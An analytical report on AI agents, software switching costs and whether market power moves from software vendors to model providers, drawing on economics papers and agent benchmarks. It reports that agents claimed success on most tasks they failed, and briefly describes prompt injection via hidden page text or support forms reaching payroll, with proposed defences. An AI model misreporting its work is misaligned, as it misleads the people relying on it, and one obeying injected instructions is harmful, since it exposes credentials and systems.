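# AI agents, software lock-in and the market power of model providers

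## The claim and the concepts it rests on

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out a task of many steps, by calling tools or by operating software as a person would. Companies have long found it expensive to switch business applications, which helps software vendors, the firms that sell those applications (usually by subscription), retain customers and maintain their prices. Agents may reduce that expense because they can take information out of one program and act on it in another. They may also make customers dependent on model providers, a small number of firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train general-purpose AI models and sell access to them.

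Suppose a firm with 1,000 staff keeps its customer records, payroll and support tickets in three applications, each from a different vendor. A customer complains that it paid for forty licences and received thirty. An agent reads the complaint in the ticketing application, finds the contract in the customer records, confirms the mistake, drafts a refund for a manager to approve, and lowers the salesperson's upcoming commission in the payroll application. Without the agent, an employee would copy the figures between applications, or the firm would pay for a connector, a program that moves data between two particular applications through their APIs (application programming interfaces, the documented way for one program to call another).

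Model providers already sell this. In February, OpenAI (2026) announced Frontier, a platform for building and running agents that connects data warehouses, customer-record systems, ticketing tools and internal applications, so that every agent works from the same information about the business. The agents store memories of past work, and each has its own identity and permissions. The first adopters included HP, Uber and State Farm, as well as Intuit and Oracle, which are software vendors themselves. The announcement is a sales document, and most of the savings it reports are from unnamed customers, but it is a good guide to the position OpenAI wants. Fortune (2026) read it as a bid to become the "operating system of the enterprise".

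### Who sells what

Between the silicon and the refund lie several markets, which analysts usually draw as layers.

| Layer | What the 1,000-person firm gets from it | Who sells it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud | The computers on which the model runs | Nvidia and AMD (chips); Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud (rented computing) |
| Model | The reading, the reasoning and the choice of the next step | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral |
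| Harness | The instructions, memory and tools around the model, and the limits on what it may do | Model providers (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code), software vendors (Salesforce's Agentforce), or the firm's own developers |
| Application | The customer records, the payroll, the tickets | Vendors such as Salesforce, SAP and Workday |
| Customer | | The firm itself, which pays for all the rest |

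A model on its own only produces output such as text. The harness is the code that turns this output into a click or an API call, keeps a record of what happened, and stops the agent from approving a refund it proposed itself.

A real firm can occupy more than one row. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted the relationships between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They describe the result as a network, since one organisation can supply another in one relationship and buy from it in the next. Google makes its own AI chips, rents out computing, trains the Gemini models and distributes them through its own products. Salesforce sells customer-record software and its own agents, and it also buys models. It expects to spend $300 million in 2026 on Anthropic tokens, the units of text by which providers bill, and almost all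 of that is for coding (The Next Web, *Salesforce expects to spend $300 million on Anthropic tokens this year*, 2026). The firm in the example may therefore pay a model provider twice, directly for its agent and indirectly through its software subscriptions.

Opinions differ on which layer will earn the most. *Model-Native Computing Architecture (2026)* rates the prospects of each by analogy with the personal computer. It compares the software that runs agents, roughly the harness, to Windows and rates its prospects highest. It expects open protocols for connecting agents to tools to bring in "low direct revenue", and applications to form a long tail with one winner in each trade. The ranking is a forecast from history and isn't supported by profit figures.

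### Switching costs, lock-in and the other terms

A switching cost is the money, time and risk involved when a customer moves from one supplier to another. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces it to investments specific to one seller that the buyer would have to make again with the next. For example, a firm that has entered 1,000 tax records into its payroll application, trained its clerks to use it and linked it to its bank would have to do all of this again with a new vendor.

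A customer is locked in when its switching cost exceeds the gain from moving to a better or cheaper supplier. Suppose a firm's payroll vendor charges $120,000 a year, a rival offers an equally good product for $84,000, and moving costs $150,000. Over a three-year contract the rival would save the firm only $108,000, so the firm stays. Now suppose an agent converts the records, tests them and prepares the new screens, cutting the cost of moving to $60,000. The firm switches and comes out $48,000 ahead. The example also shows why Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, call lock-in "seldom absolute". Even at the original switching cost, a firm that looked five years ahead would move, because it would save $180,000 over that period.

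A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. It can be direct, as when the firm's suppliers adopt the same ticketing application and can pass tickets across. It can also be indirect, as when a popular customer-record application attracts consultants and add-ons that benefit the firm without its dealing with the other users. Farrell and Klemperer explain that switching costs link one buyer's purchases over time, while network effects link the purchases of different buyers. An agent that carries the firm's records to a new application does not bring the consultants along, so cheaper migration could cut switching costs sharply and leave an indirect network effect almost unchanged.

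Multi-homing means using two or more competing suppliers at the same time. The firm multi-homes if it runs its support agent on an Anthropic model and its sales agent on a Google one. The duplication costs the firm something, but if one supplier raises its price, the firm is already using another.

A platform is a product on which other firms build and sell their own products, on terms its owner sets. The customer-record application becomes one when outside developers sell add-ons for it. Harnesses are developing in the same direction. *Harness Engineering (2026)*, a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, documents a plugin marketplace inside Codex and a feature that imports a user's saved sessions from Claude Code. Rivals seldom build importers for each other's files unless those files have begun to keep customers from switching. Willing (2026), in *Salesforce Reframes AI Model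 Competition Around Enterprise Work and Agents*, reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, raised the possibility on a February 2026 earnings call that the models themselves might become platforms, as Windows and iOS did.

Complements are products that customers use together, so a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Commoditisation happens when a product becomes so interchangeable with its rivals that its price falls towards cost. A seller benefits when its complement becomes a commodity. If handling a ticket is worth $5 to a firm and competition cuts the price of the model's work from $2 to 50 cents, the supplier of another part that the firm cannot replace can ask for some of the $1.50 saved. *Token Economics for LLM Agents (2026)* applies this to the model providers themselves: as the price of tokens falls, profit moves to the interface and to the stored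 history of the customer's work.

Much of the public disagreement is about which product will become the commodity. In December 2024 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, described business applications as databases with business rules on top. He expected agents to take over the rules and thought the notion of a business application could "collapse" (Fisher, 2024, *Microsoft CEO*). On that view the model is a substitute for much of a business application such as payroll, and what remains is storage. Marc Benioff, by contrast, compared models in August 2026 to chips and routers, which customers use without knowing the brand, and placed the highest value in the application (Willing, 2026, *Marc Benioff Maintains "There is No SaaSpocalypse"*). For him the model is a cheap complement to the application. Benioff sells applications, so his view suits his business. Nadella's interests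 are more mixed, since Microsoft sells both business applications and the cloud computing on which agents run.

### Two theses from one paper

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the most sweeping academic claim that agents will weaken software vendors. It begins by arguing that applications stay closed for several reasons. Connectors are expensive to write and maintain, so firms never build many that would be useful. Market leaders have little wish to make data exchange easy, because that would make it easier for customers to leave. Terms of service commonly forbid automated access.

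Marro and Torr's argument relies on two abilities of agents. An agent can translate between data formats and write the connecting code itself, which removes most of the engineering cost. It can also work through the screens that vendors build for human users, so a vendor cannot keep it out just by withholding an API. They conclude that interoperability, the ability of different systems to exchange and use each other's information, becomes far cheaper and "effectively unavoidable". In their account, customers can then migrate or multi-home, new entrants can connect to dominant services, and vendors no longer gain from closing their platforms. Marro and Torr call this outcome universal interoperability. A more modest term, agent-mediated interoperability, means that two applications exchange data or trigger each other's functions through an agent, without a purpose-built connector.

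"Cheaper" and "unavoidable" are separate claims and need separate support. The ability to translate formats affects cost, but whether a vendor can refuse depends partly on contracts, courts and technical countermeasures. An agent that can operate any screen may still have no right to do so. Marro and Torr themselves mention terms that prohibit scraping and a Cloudflare tool that leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages.

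The same paper lists the rival thesis among the risks. Marro and Torr concede that agents may move lock-in from the API to the model and the agent framework, which this report calls the harness. This could happen because an agent service with enough users gains bargaining power over the services it connects to, and because the owner of a closed model may steer users towards its commercial partners. They reply that these are problems of engineering and governance, and that open-source frameworks and models are the best defence. They do not estimate how likely the shift is.

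They rely on Agranat and Gal's *Fueling Concentration* (2025) for the point about bargaining power, but that paper covers a somewhat different subject, agents that buy and sell for their users. An agent that represents a quarter of a retailer's customers can demand better terms, which attract more users, and the market tips towards a few large agents. This is a network effect among an agent's users. It would matter to the 1,000-person firm if an agent did its purchasing, but it does not explain why the firm would find it hard to change the model that handles its refunds.

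Fideres, an economic consultancy, attributes lock-in to what a business builds around a model: workflows, connectors, specially tuned agents and staff who know how to use them. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself (2026)* describes a form of dependence that older software did not create, in addition to the familiar ties to an application or a cloud. In this "software production lock-in", an organisation can no longer easily make or change its software without a particular AI model and its tools. For example, a firm that replaces its ticketing vendor's software with a program written by a coding agent would own the program but still depend on the agent to maintain it. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, describes the same combination of owning the code and depending on outside AI infrastructure.

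### What the shift requires

For market power to pass from software vendors to model providers, four conditions must hold together.

For the claim to hold, software must become easier to replace. *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* describes a future in which agents run a whole migration, from matching data structures to testing the new connections. It predicts lasting lock-in only where a customer cannot export its history or its trading partners refuse to move. Klotz is more cautious about firms writing their own replacements. As a rule of thumb, running and maintaining an application accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of its lifetime cost, so cheaper coding reduces the smaller share. He expects firms to keep buying their systems of record, the applications that hold the authoritative data on customers, staff, money or stock. All three applications in the example could count as systems of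 record, payroll most clearly.

The claim also requires that vendors cannot block agents, or charge so much for access that customers gain nothing by using them. A vendor that controls the only practical route to the firm's payroll data can keep the firm locked in, however capable the agent is.

The argument depends on models being hard to replace, but agents may make models, as well as other software, easier to replace. An agent that can translate a payroll database into a rival's format can probably also translate prompts, connectors and stored memories, and Fideres accepts that AI may weaken lock-in to models in this way. Nadella advises companies to keep the harness, the context and the memory separate from the model, so that work can continue if any one model disappears. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Warns That Companies Embracing AI Could Drive Themselves Out*, notes that Microsoft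 profits when companies follow this advice, because it rents out the computers on which they would run their own models. Salesforce says its harness already lets it and its customers swap one foundation model for another.

Finally, model providers must be able to charge dependent customers more. Farrell and Klemperer explain that this does not follow automatically, because sellers who expect to keep a customer compete hard to win that customer first, with introductory offers and price wars. In the simplest models, the early discounts fully compensate the buyer for the high prices that come later. They add that the compensation is usually incomplete in real markets, and that switching costs probably raise prices on balance.

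The conditions can fail separately, with different consequences for the firm. If applications and models both become easy to replace, the firm gains at the expense of both sets of suppliers. If applications stay hard to replace and models become hard to replace too, the firm has a fourth supplier that it cannot easily drop. The following sections examine each condition in turn, starting with the technical claim that an agent can connect applications whose makers never meant them to connect, because the other conditions depend on it.

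## How agents connect applications that were not built to connect

An agent can connect applications by writing code that converts data between them or by operating their screens, the two abilities on which Marro and Torr rely. It can also move a firm's data to a new application in a single migration, or rebuild a function the firm still needs, so that the firm can cancel the old application. These methods differ in cost, reliability and how much the firm still needs the agent afterwards.

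### Converting one format into another

Suppose the 1,000-person firm wants to transfer new recruits' records from its hiring application to payroll. The agent first reads the documentation for both APIs and a few sample records. The hiring application stores the start date as "03/04/2026" and the salary as a yearly amount in dollars. Payroll requires dates with the year first and a monthly salary in cents. The agent matches the corresponding fields, then writes a short program that fetches a record, rearranges the date, converts the salary and submits the result. The firm ends up with the program and a field mapping, which lists the fields that correspond.

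Marro and Torr point to research systems that already perform these steps. RestGPT reads an API's description and writes Python code to call the API and reshape the reply. Gorilla looks up the current documentation before it writes a call, so its calls stay accurate when an API changes.

The model's share of the cost is small. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the agent reads two million tokens of documentation and test results and writes 200,000 tokens, the converter costs $24 in model fees. It then runs as ordinary code, without a model. Sending a million records through the model, at 500 input and 200 output tokens per record, would cost $12,000.

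The typical failure is a wrong mapping that produces no error message. "03/04/2026" means 3 April in London and 4 March in New York, and a converter that misreads it will pay people from the wrong month. If the two applications share 40 fields and the agent has a 99% chance of matching each one correctly, it gets the whole mapping right only about 67% of the time. But the mistake repeats in every record, so a clerk who compares payroll totals before and after the conversion has a good chance of finding it. Marro and Torr add that the firm must maintain each prompt and parsing rule, and that any of these can break when the model or either application changes.

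For a single job, such as the refund in the earlier example, an agent can skip the converter and call each API itself. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) measures how well agents do this. Shepard and Salimans, who work for Zapier, a company that sells connections between business applications, built simulated versions of 47 applications with about 500 API functions in total. The agent gets a request, a tool that searches the API documentation by keyword and a tool that sends calls. A program checks whether the right data ended up in the right places, and gives no credit for a partly finished task.

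In one task published on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent must mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The customer records include three companies with nearly the same name, and the exchange-rate sheet contains an outdated rate. The rule on whom to notify is in an email that is not mentioned in the request.

In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of such tasks at $1.80 per task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 9.6% at $0.54. In the comparison on Anthropic's page, the newer models Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 score 53.9% and 51.4%. Zapier's best scores by business function range from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations.

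Even in April, agents had more trouble with the firm's untidy records and its own rules than with the API calls themselves. When Shepard and Salimans gave agents a sheet of hints about which functions to call, small models scored around 80 to 100%. On simple workflows with explicit instructions, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%. Agents failed because they stopped searching too early, assumed that data was in the customer records when it was in a spreadsheet, or handled part of a list and treated the job as done. A cheaper connector would not prevent these failures, because it leaves the firm's records and rules as they are.

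Opus reported success in 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%, so a firm can't rely on the agent to flag its mistakes. GPT-6 Astra passes 41.4% of the tasks in AutomationBench, though OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a sales page for businesses, contrasts the model with AI systems that need custom integrations before they deliver value. Zapier made the tasks deliberately hard, so routine work should go better, but someone still has to check it.

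### Operating the screen

Many applications let an employee do things on the screen that a program cannot do through the API. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which presents a family of models for operating computers, describes screen control as the "last mile" of software automation for this reason. The agent receives a goal and a screenshot, and on web pages it often receives the page's underlying structure. The model locates the right button or field and returns an action, such as a click at particular coordinates. The harness performs the click and sends back a new screenshot, and this repeats until the model stops.

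To lower a commission in a payroll application without an API, the agent would find the salesperson, open the record, change the figure, save it and check that the new figure appears. The firm would then have a corrected record but no program that it could run next month without a model.

Scores on tests of this ability have risen quickly. The table counts only tasks that agents finished completely.

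| Test | Typical task | Earlier score | Later score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Jobs on a handful of simulated websites | 8.87% (March 2023) | 71.6% (January 2026) | 78.24% |
| OSWorld | Desktop jobs of about two minutes | 12.24% (original test) | Above 85% (July 2026, OSWorld-Verified) | 72.36% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Jobs of about 1.6 hours, often across several applications | 20.6% (June 2026) | 41.7% (Claude Fable 5.1, altered tasks and grading) | — |

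Marro and Torr use the WebArena figures to support their claim that a sufficiently advanced agent can replicate anything a person can do at a computer. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports OSWorld results in which agents outscore people, although the human score comes from the original test and the latest agent scores come from OSWorld-Verified. WebArena and OSWorld both consist mostly of short tasks.

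*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a better guide to office work. In one of its 108 tasks, the agent submits an expense claim through an old reimbursement portal. It has to find the right amount in messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, react to a new message that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The best agent in June, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, and completion fell towards zero on the longest ones. Agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check, but they rarely had trouble operating the controls.

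Newer models score higher, but their makers mostly report partial credit, which counts how many of a task's checkpoints the agent reached. An agent can earn most of the credit for an expense claim by putting every receipt in place, even if it never submits the claim and the employee isn't reimbursed. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task on the part of OSWorld 2.0 that works offline, against 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the previous model. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 89.3% on the successor test, OSWorld 2.1. Steel's *OSWorld 2*, a leaderboard of self-reported results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% without.

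Each step needs another call to the model, so this route is slow and expensive. Steel lists an agent from Simular, a company that helped write the benchmark, at $15.70 per task and 28.25% full completion. That comes to about $56 per completed task, not counting the cost of checking which tasks were completed. For this reason, Shepard and Salimans, whose employer sells API connections, consider APIs more practical for high-volume work.

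Agents that score well on familiar software may not do as well on other programs. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which tested a wider range of programs, GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of tasks. Two small open models that had scored 52.3% and 46.1% on the OSWorld benchmark fell to 5.7% and 10.9%. This weakens the claim that agents can connect any two services, because firms are most likely to need screen control for old or obscure applications that lack an API.

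Older automation scripts click at fixed places or follow fixed paths through a page, so they break when a vendor moves a button. An agent can look for the button again. Marro and Torr count this as a major advantage, but they also warn that a small change in a page can break an agent's work in ways that are hard to trace.

A more serious danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A web page might contain a hidden instruction to paste the agent's login details into a form. Text that arrives through an API, such as a customer's complaint, can also contain such instructions.

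Firms can get screen control without buying it from the largest American providers. Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, the company behind NorthCUA, has released its models and harness code, and its largest model beat two much bigger Chinese models, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3, on the desktop test OSWorld-Verified. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, therefore give firms at least a fallback.

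### Moving the data and leaving

In a migration, the agent starts from a full export of the old application's data, the new application's data format and the rules that staff rely on. It writes a converter and runs it on a copy of the data. Staff compare record counts and totals, often run both applications side by side for a pay cycle, and then switch the old one off. The new application then holds the firm's data, and the firm no longer needs the agent to connect the two.

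If the firm wants only one function of the old application, such as the commission calculation, the agent can instead write a program that reproduces it, using past inputs and results as tests. The firm then has to maintain the new program, and Klotz considers maintenance the larger part of the lifetime cost.

Model fees are unlikely to decide whether a migration pays. In the earlier payroll example, an agent cut the cost of moving from $150,000 to $60,000. Even if the converter used a hundred times as many tokens as assumed above, model fees would come to $2,400, so most of the $60,000 would go on checking, retraining and running two applications at once.

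Typical migration failures include missing history, rules that nobody wrote down, and other applications that still send data to the old one. Silently skipping records is a common mistake in AutomationBench, but a simple count would show if an agent had left out twelve of 1,000 employees. Errors are harder to repair if nobody notices them until the firm has cancelled the old application, because the original data may be gone, so a careful firm keeps a read-only copy.

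There is little evidence on complete migrations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra passes 63.9% of its internal database-migration tasks, up from 42.7% for the previous model, but outsiders cannot judge how closely those tasks resemble moving a payroll application. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* relays the payments company Stripe's statement that Fable 5 compressed five months of engineering work into days, and mentions a codebase of 50 million lines. This is a customer's testimonial for a product launch, and it concerns code, which is easier to test than a finance department's habits. The claim that agents make it cheap to leave a vendor therefore rests mainly on tests of the separate steps.

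### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It would complete a 20-step task about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). *OSWorld 2.0* recorded an average of 318 tool calls for one leading model, and over that many steps the same agent would succeed about 4% of the time.

Real agents do better than this because some mistakes are harmless and agents can correct others. An agent that catches and repairs half of its mistakes would complete the 20-step task about 90% of the time. Agents in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their budget on finding and fixing their errors, so better checking could probably have helped a good deal.

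The effect also shows up in business tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon completes 94% of the individual objectives in Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, a version of Zapier's test that gives partial credit. The model scores 53.9% on Zapier's own version, which requires every objective in a task to be met. If a task had ten independent objectives and the model had a 94% chance of completing each, it would complete the whole task 54% of the time. The close match is partly luck, because the two versions grade differently, but the calculation shows how an agent can complete nearly all objectives and still fail almost half of its tasks.

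For the refund, this is a reason to require the manager's approval just before the payment, the hardest step to reverse, rather than at every step.

### One agent in the middle

Suppose the firm has 100 applications and wants any two of them to exchange data. With a separate connector for each pair, it needs 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 connectors. If every application connects to one agent instead, it needs 100 links, and a 101st application would need one more link instead of 100 more connectors.

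The actual saving is smaller, because no firm needs to connect every pair of applications and connection hubs existed before agents. *Introducing AutomationBench* reports more than 9,000 ready-made integrations on Zapier's platform, plus over 140,000 private ones that businesses built for their internal systems. Agents add the ability to create missing links on demand and decide what to do with the incoming data.

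The simpler arrangement creates a common point of failure. A fault in the agent or its model interrupts every link at once, whereas a fault in one of 4,950 separate connectors cuts off only one pair of applications. A firm can avoid much of this risk by having the agent write converters that run without it, so that the firm needs the agent only for repairs. Screen control doesn't allow this, because the model takes part in every step. The route a firm chooses therefore partly determines how dependent it becomes on its model provider.

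An agent that connects the 100 applications may also have permission to act in all of them, which makes prompt injection more dangerous. An attacker who plants instructions in a public support form could reach the payroll application through the agent that reads the form. Marro and Torr propose three layers of protection. A signed document would list what the agent may do, a checker would compare each action with that list before the agent carries it out, and a third layer would halt or reverse actions that broke the rules. They accept that the checker is the hard part, since it must be fast and must not keep interrupting the user with false alarms.

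GPT-6 Astra scores 2.4% on OpenAI's internal safety benchmark for computer use, compared with 22.0% for the previous model (lower is better). But the benchmark measures general misbehaviour, so a low score does not show that the model would resist a determined attacker.

### The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

The 100 links take even less work to build if applications use a common format to interact with agents. The two main standards for this are now the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which covers how an agent uses a tool or data source, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which covers how one agent delegates work to another.

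An application connects to MCP through a server, a program that lists the available tools and runs them on request. A sample message in the project's July release notes, Model Context Protocol (2026), contains the protocol version, the method (a tool call), the tool's name ("search"), the arguments (a query for "otters") and the name and version of the calling program. In the refund example, the tool might be "update commission" and the arguments an employee number and an amount. If the server needs a confirmation, it replies that it requires input, and the calling program repeats the request with the answer attached.

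Under the July version, each request carries everything the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it. The message's header also includes the method and tool name, so a gateway can check permissions or count calls without reading the rest of the message. This helps the firm control its agents and gives vendors a convenient place to charge for access or refuse it. Developers download the protocol's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, although downloads are a poor measure of how many firms rely on it.

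*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the four main objects in A2A. An agent card is a file, kept at a fixed web address, that describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as working, completed or waiting for input. A message carries text, files, links or structured data, and an artifact is whatever the task produces.

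Through A2A, the firm's agent could ask the payroll vendor's agent to correct a commission and receive a revised pay statement as the artifact. It would not see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Because the vendor's agent chooses the steps, the vendor keeps more control over how outsiders use its application than it does through MCP, where the customer's agent chooses them.

Marro and Torr worried that each standard had come from a single company, MCP from Anthropic and A2A from Google. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), which the Linux Foundation, a host of open-source projects, announced in December 2025. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI made the founding contributions, and Anthropic's was MCP. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and it moved to the new foundation on 17 August 2026, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open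 agentic stack* (2026). More than 150 organisations back A2A, including competitors such as Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP. A governing board sets the new foundation's direction, and the foundation lists eight founding members in its top tier. No company can now change either standard alone, though firms that sell models helped to found the body that oversees them.

MCP and A2A fix the form of a message but not the meaning of the business data in it. One payroll vendor's "base pay" may include a housing allowance that another vendor records separately, and an agent that moves between them has to work this out. Payment authorisation is covered by a separate protocol, AP2, which Google Cloud and PayPal are developing. Neither standard transfers the memories an agent has built up when a firm changes its model provider. The standards also do not require a vendor to run a server, to offer agents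 every function that employees can use on screen, or to charge a particular price for access.

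## What lower switching costs do to software prices and profits

If agents make it cheaper for a firm to leave its software vendor, the vendor can no longer charge as much to customers that want to leave. Customers may not pay less in total, because vendors then have less reason to offer introductory discounts. Who gains depends on whether vendors anticipated the change and how they set their prices.

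### Two vendors and two periods

Farrell and Klemperer start with a market of two vendors and one customer. The vendors sell identical applications, and serving the customer costs either of them c per period. The customer needs the application for two periods, values it at more than c + s, and would have to spend s to change vendor in between. The vendors cannot commit in the first period to a price for the second.

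Suppose serving a user costs a vendor $40 per period (c) and switching vendors costs the customer $30 per user (s). In the second period, the rival won't charge less than $40 because it has no later period in which to recover a loss. Switching would cost the customer another $30, so its current vendor can charge just under $70 and earn a margin of about $30. Both vendors know this in the first period, so each is willing to lose up to $30 to win the customer, and they bid the price down to $10, or c − s. The customer pays about $80 per user over the two periods, the same as it would with no switching cost.

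Now suppose that agents become good at migration after the customer has signed, and s falls to $5. The vendor can charge only $45 in the second period, so it recovers just $5 of the $30 discount it gave to win the customer. If both vendors had foreseen the fall in s, they would have offered a smaller discount, and the first price would have been $35.

| | First price | Second price | Customer's total | Vendor's profit |
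|---|---|---|---|---|
| s stays at $30 | $10 | $70 | $80 | $0 |
| s falls to $5 unexpectedly | $10 | $45 | $55 | −$25 |
| s falls to $5, as both vendors foresaw | $35 | $45 | $80 | $0 |

The loss therefore falls mainly on vendors with a large installed base of existing customers. A mature vendor with 1,000 locked-in users and 200 new ones earns $30,000 from the old users and loses $6,000 on the new ones, for a profit of $24,000. After switching costs fall, it earns $5,000 and loses $1,000, so its profit drops to $4,000. A young vendor with 200 locked-in users and 1,000 new ones goes from losing $24,000 to losing $4,000, because it no longer has to offer such steep discounts. Its new users will bring in less profit next year, which offsets most of this improvement, but the young vendor needs much less outside money in the meantime.

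Nobody switches in any of these cases. The vendor cuts its price to $45 to keep the customer, so a count of migrations would miss most of the effect. Renewal prices would show it better. The vendor must believe that the customer could leave, though, and this is less credible if the agent often fails on long tasks.

### When the customer's total changes

Serving one more user of an application often costs very little, so the result that the total stays the same no longer holds. If c is $5 and s is $30, competition should push the first price to −$25. But a vendor that paid firms to sign up would attract firms that took the money and left, a problem Farrell and Klemperer point out for very low introductory prices in general. Suppose vendors therefore stop at zero. The customer pays nothing at first and $35 later, although serving it costs only $10 in total. With s at $5, it pays nothing at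 first and $10 later. The customer saves $25, even if everyone expected s to fall.

Vendors may not keep that $25 as profit while switching costs are high. They can spend it on sales staff and advertising to win customers, which Farrell and Klemperer note leaves customers worse off and vendors no better off. In that case, the main effect of lower switching costs is to remove this wasteful spending.

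A price that starts low and ends high also distorts what customers buy. In Klemperer's example of a cheap printer with expensive ink, people buy too good a printer and then print too little. A firm might take on too many licences at $10 and then ration them at $70. If the switching cost s falls to $5, the prices become $35 and $45, much closer to the cost of $40, so the firm makes better choices even when its total bill does not fall.

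The vendor also cannot charge more in the second period than the application is worth to the customer. If a coding agent can build and maintain an adequate substitute for $55 per user, the vendor cannot charge $70, even if moving to the rival vendor still costs $30. Lock-in can also hurt customers through lower quality, such as slow support, so some of the benefit of easier switching might not appear as lower prices.

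### One price for old and new customers

The two-period story applies best when a vendor can charge its old and new customers different prices. Klemperer observes that this is easiest where the parties negotiate each price, as large firms usually do with software vendors. A vendor that sells to small firms from a public price list has to charge everyone the same price.

Suppose such a vendor charges $70 and would have to cut its price to $50 to attract 200 new users. With 1,000 locked-in users, the cut costs $20,000 in lost margin and brings in $2,000 from the newcomers, so it is profitable only if each newcomer brings more than $90 in later profit. A vendor with 100 locked-in users loses $2,000 and gets $2,000 back at once, so it lowers its price. Economists call the large vendor's reluctance the "fat cat" effect. In Farrell and Klemperer's account, it makes large market shares shrink and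 small ones grow, unless the large vendor has much lower costs. If agents then cut s to $5, the locked-in users will pay only $45, and the large vendor no longer has a reason to avoid competing for new ones.

Contracts also renew more than once. Farrell and Klemperer solve a version in which customers stay for many periods, new vendors can enter freely and no vendor can tell an old customer from a new one. Suppose a dollar from the same customer next period is worth 80 cents today, allowing for interest and the chance that the customer closes down. With c at $40 and s at $30, new vendors charge $16 and established vendors charge $46. The $6 margin on a locked-in customer adds up to $30 over the customer's expected life. If s falls to $5, the prices become $36 and $41, and the locked-in customer is worth $5. The established vendor's annual margin falls by $5, much less than in the two-period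 case, but the loss per locked-in customer is the same $25.

Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs raise prices on balance, partly because of what buyers expect when there are only a few vendors. Buyers who know that a low price now tends to lead to a higher one later respond weakly to discounts. Buyers who can switch easily have less reason to worry about later increases, so they respond more to discounts, and vendors have more reason to offer them. The argument reverses if buyers expect a price cut to last longer than their own preferences. Farrell and Klemperer also say they know of no convincing field evidence on profits, only supportive laboratory experiments.

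### Orange juice and toll-free numbers

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, disputed the usual expectation. In many earlier models, products were identical or customers never switched after buying. In their model, products differ and customers' preferences vary from one purchase to the next, so some customers switch despite the cost. Each seller sets its price knowing that a sale today makes the buyer more likely to return.

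In the basic version of the model, with two sellers and a unit cost of 0.5, the average price paid first falls and then rises as the switching cost goes up.

| Switching cost | Average price paid |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 1.86 |
| 8 | 2.81 |

In a model by Dubé and colleagues, when the switching cost is 2, the seller with the loyal customer charges 1.89 and its rival charges 0.56, barely above cost. The rival charges little to win a customer who will be loyal later, and the incumbent cannot raise its price far without losing the customer. When they made the sellers ignore future profits, the rival no longer had this motive, and prices rose steadily with switching costs. Prices also rose when they made the products identical.

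*Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* also estimates how large switching costs are for real shoppers. It uses data on the purchases of 2,100 households in a Midwestern American city from 1993 to 1995, drawing on 354 households that bought refrigerated orange juice and 444 that bought margarine. Temporary price cuts made the estimate possible, because a household that tries another brand during a sale and keeps buying it at the normal price is probably acting on habit as well as taste. The average switching cost was 19% of the price for orange juice and 13% for margarine. At those levels, simulated prices were lower than with no switching cost. In the 2009 journal version, they are up to 18% lower, and they do not rise above the no-switching-cost level even when the switching cost is about as large as the price.

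Agents that lower switching costs may therefore raise or lower software prices, depending on how high those costs were to begin with. In the basic version of the model, cutting the switching cost from 8 to 2 halves the average price, but cutting it from 2 to 0 raises the price by a quarter. In the payroll example, an agent cut the cost of leaving from 125% of a year's fees to 50%. Taken literally, the basic version puts the firm near the bottom of the curve, and the agent would raise the average price by roughly a tenth. That is not a forecast, because Dubé and colleagues assumed sellers who value next period's profit almost as much as today's, which is more reasonable for weekly groceries than for annual contracts. A vendor that discounts the future more heavily has less reason to keep prices low to win loyal customers, and the curve then looks more like the conventional one, in which lower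 switching costs reduce prices.

The telephone industry offers a case much closer to business software. Until May 1993, an American firm that changed the carrier for its toll-free line had to give up its number, which it had usually printed on its stationery and advertisements. A new switching system then let firms keep their numbers. Viard used this change as a test in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* Regulations helped by requiring carriers to charge old and new customers the same price. He compared AT&T contracts that included toll-free service with contracts that did not, since customers could always take other services elsewhere.

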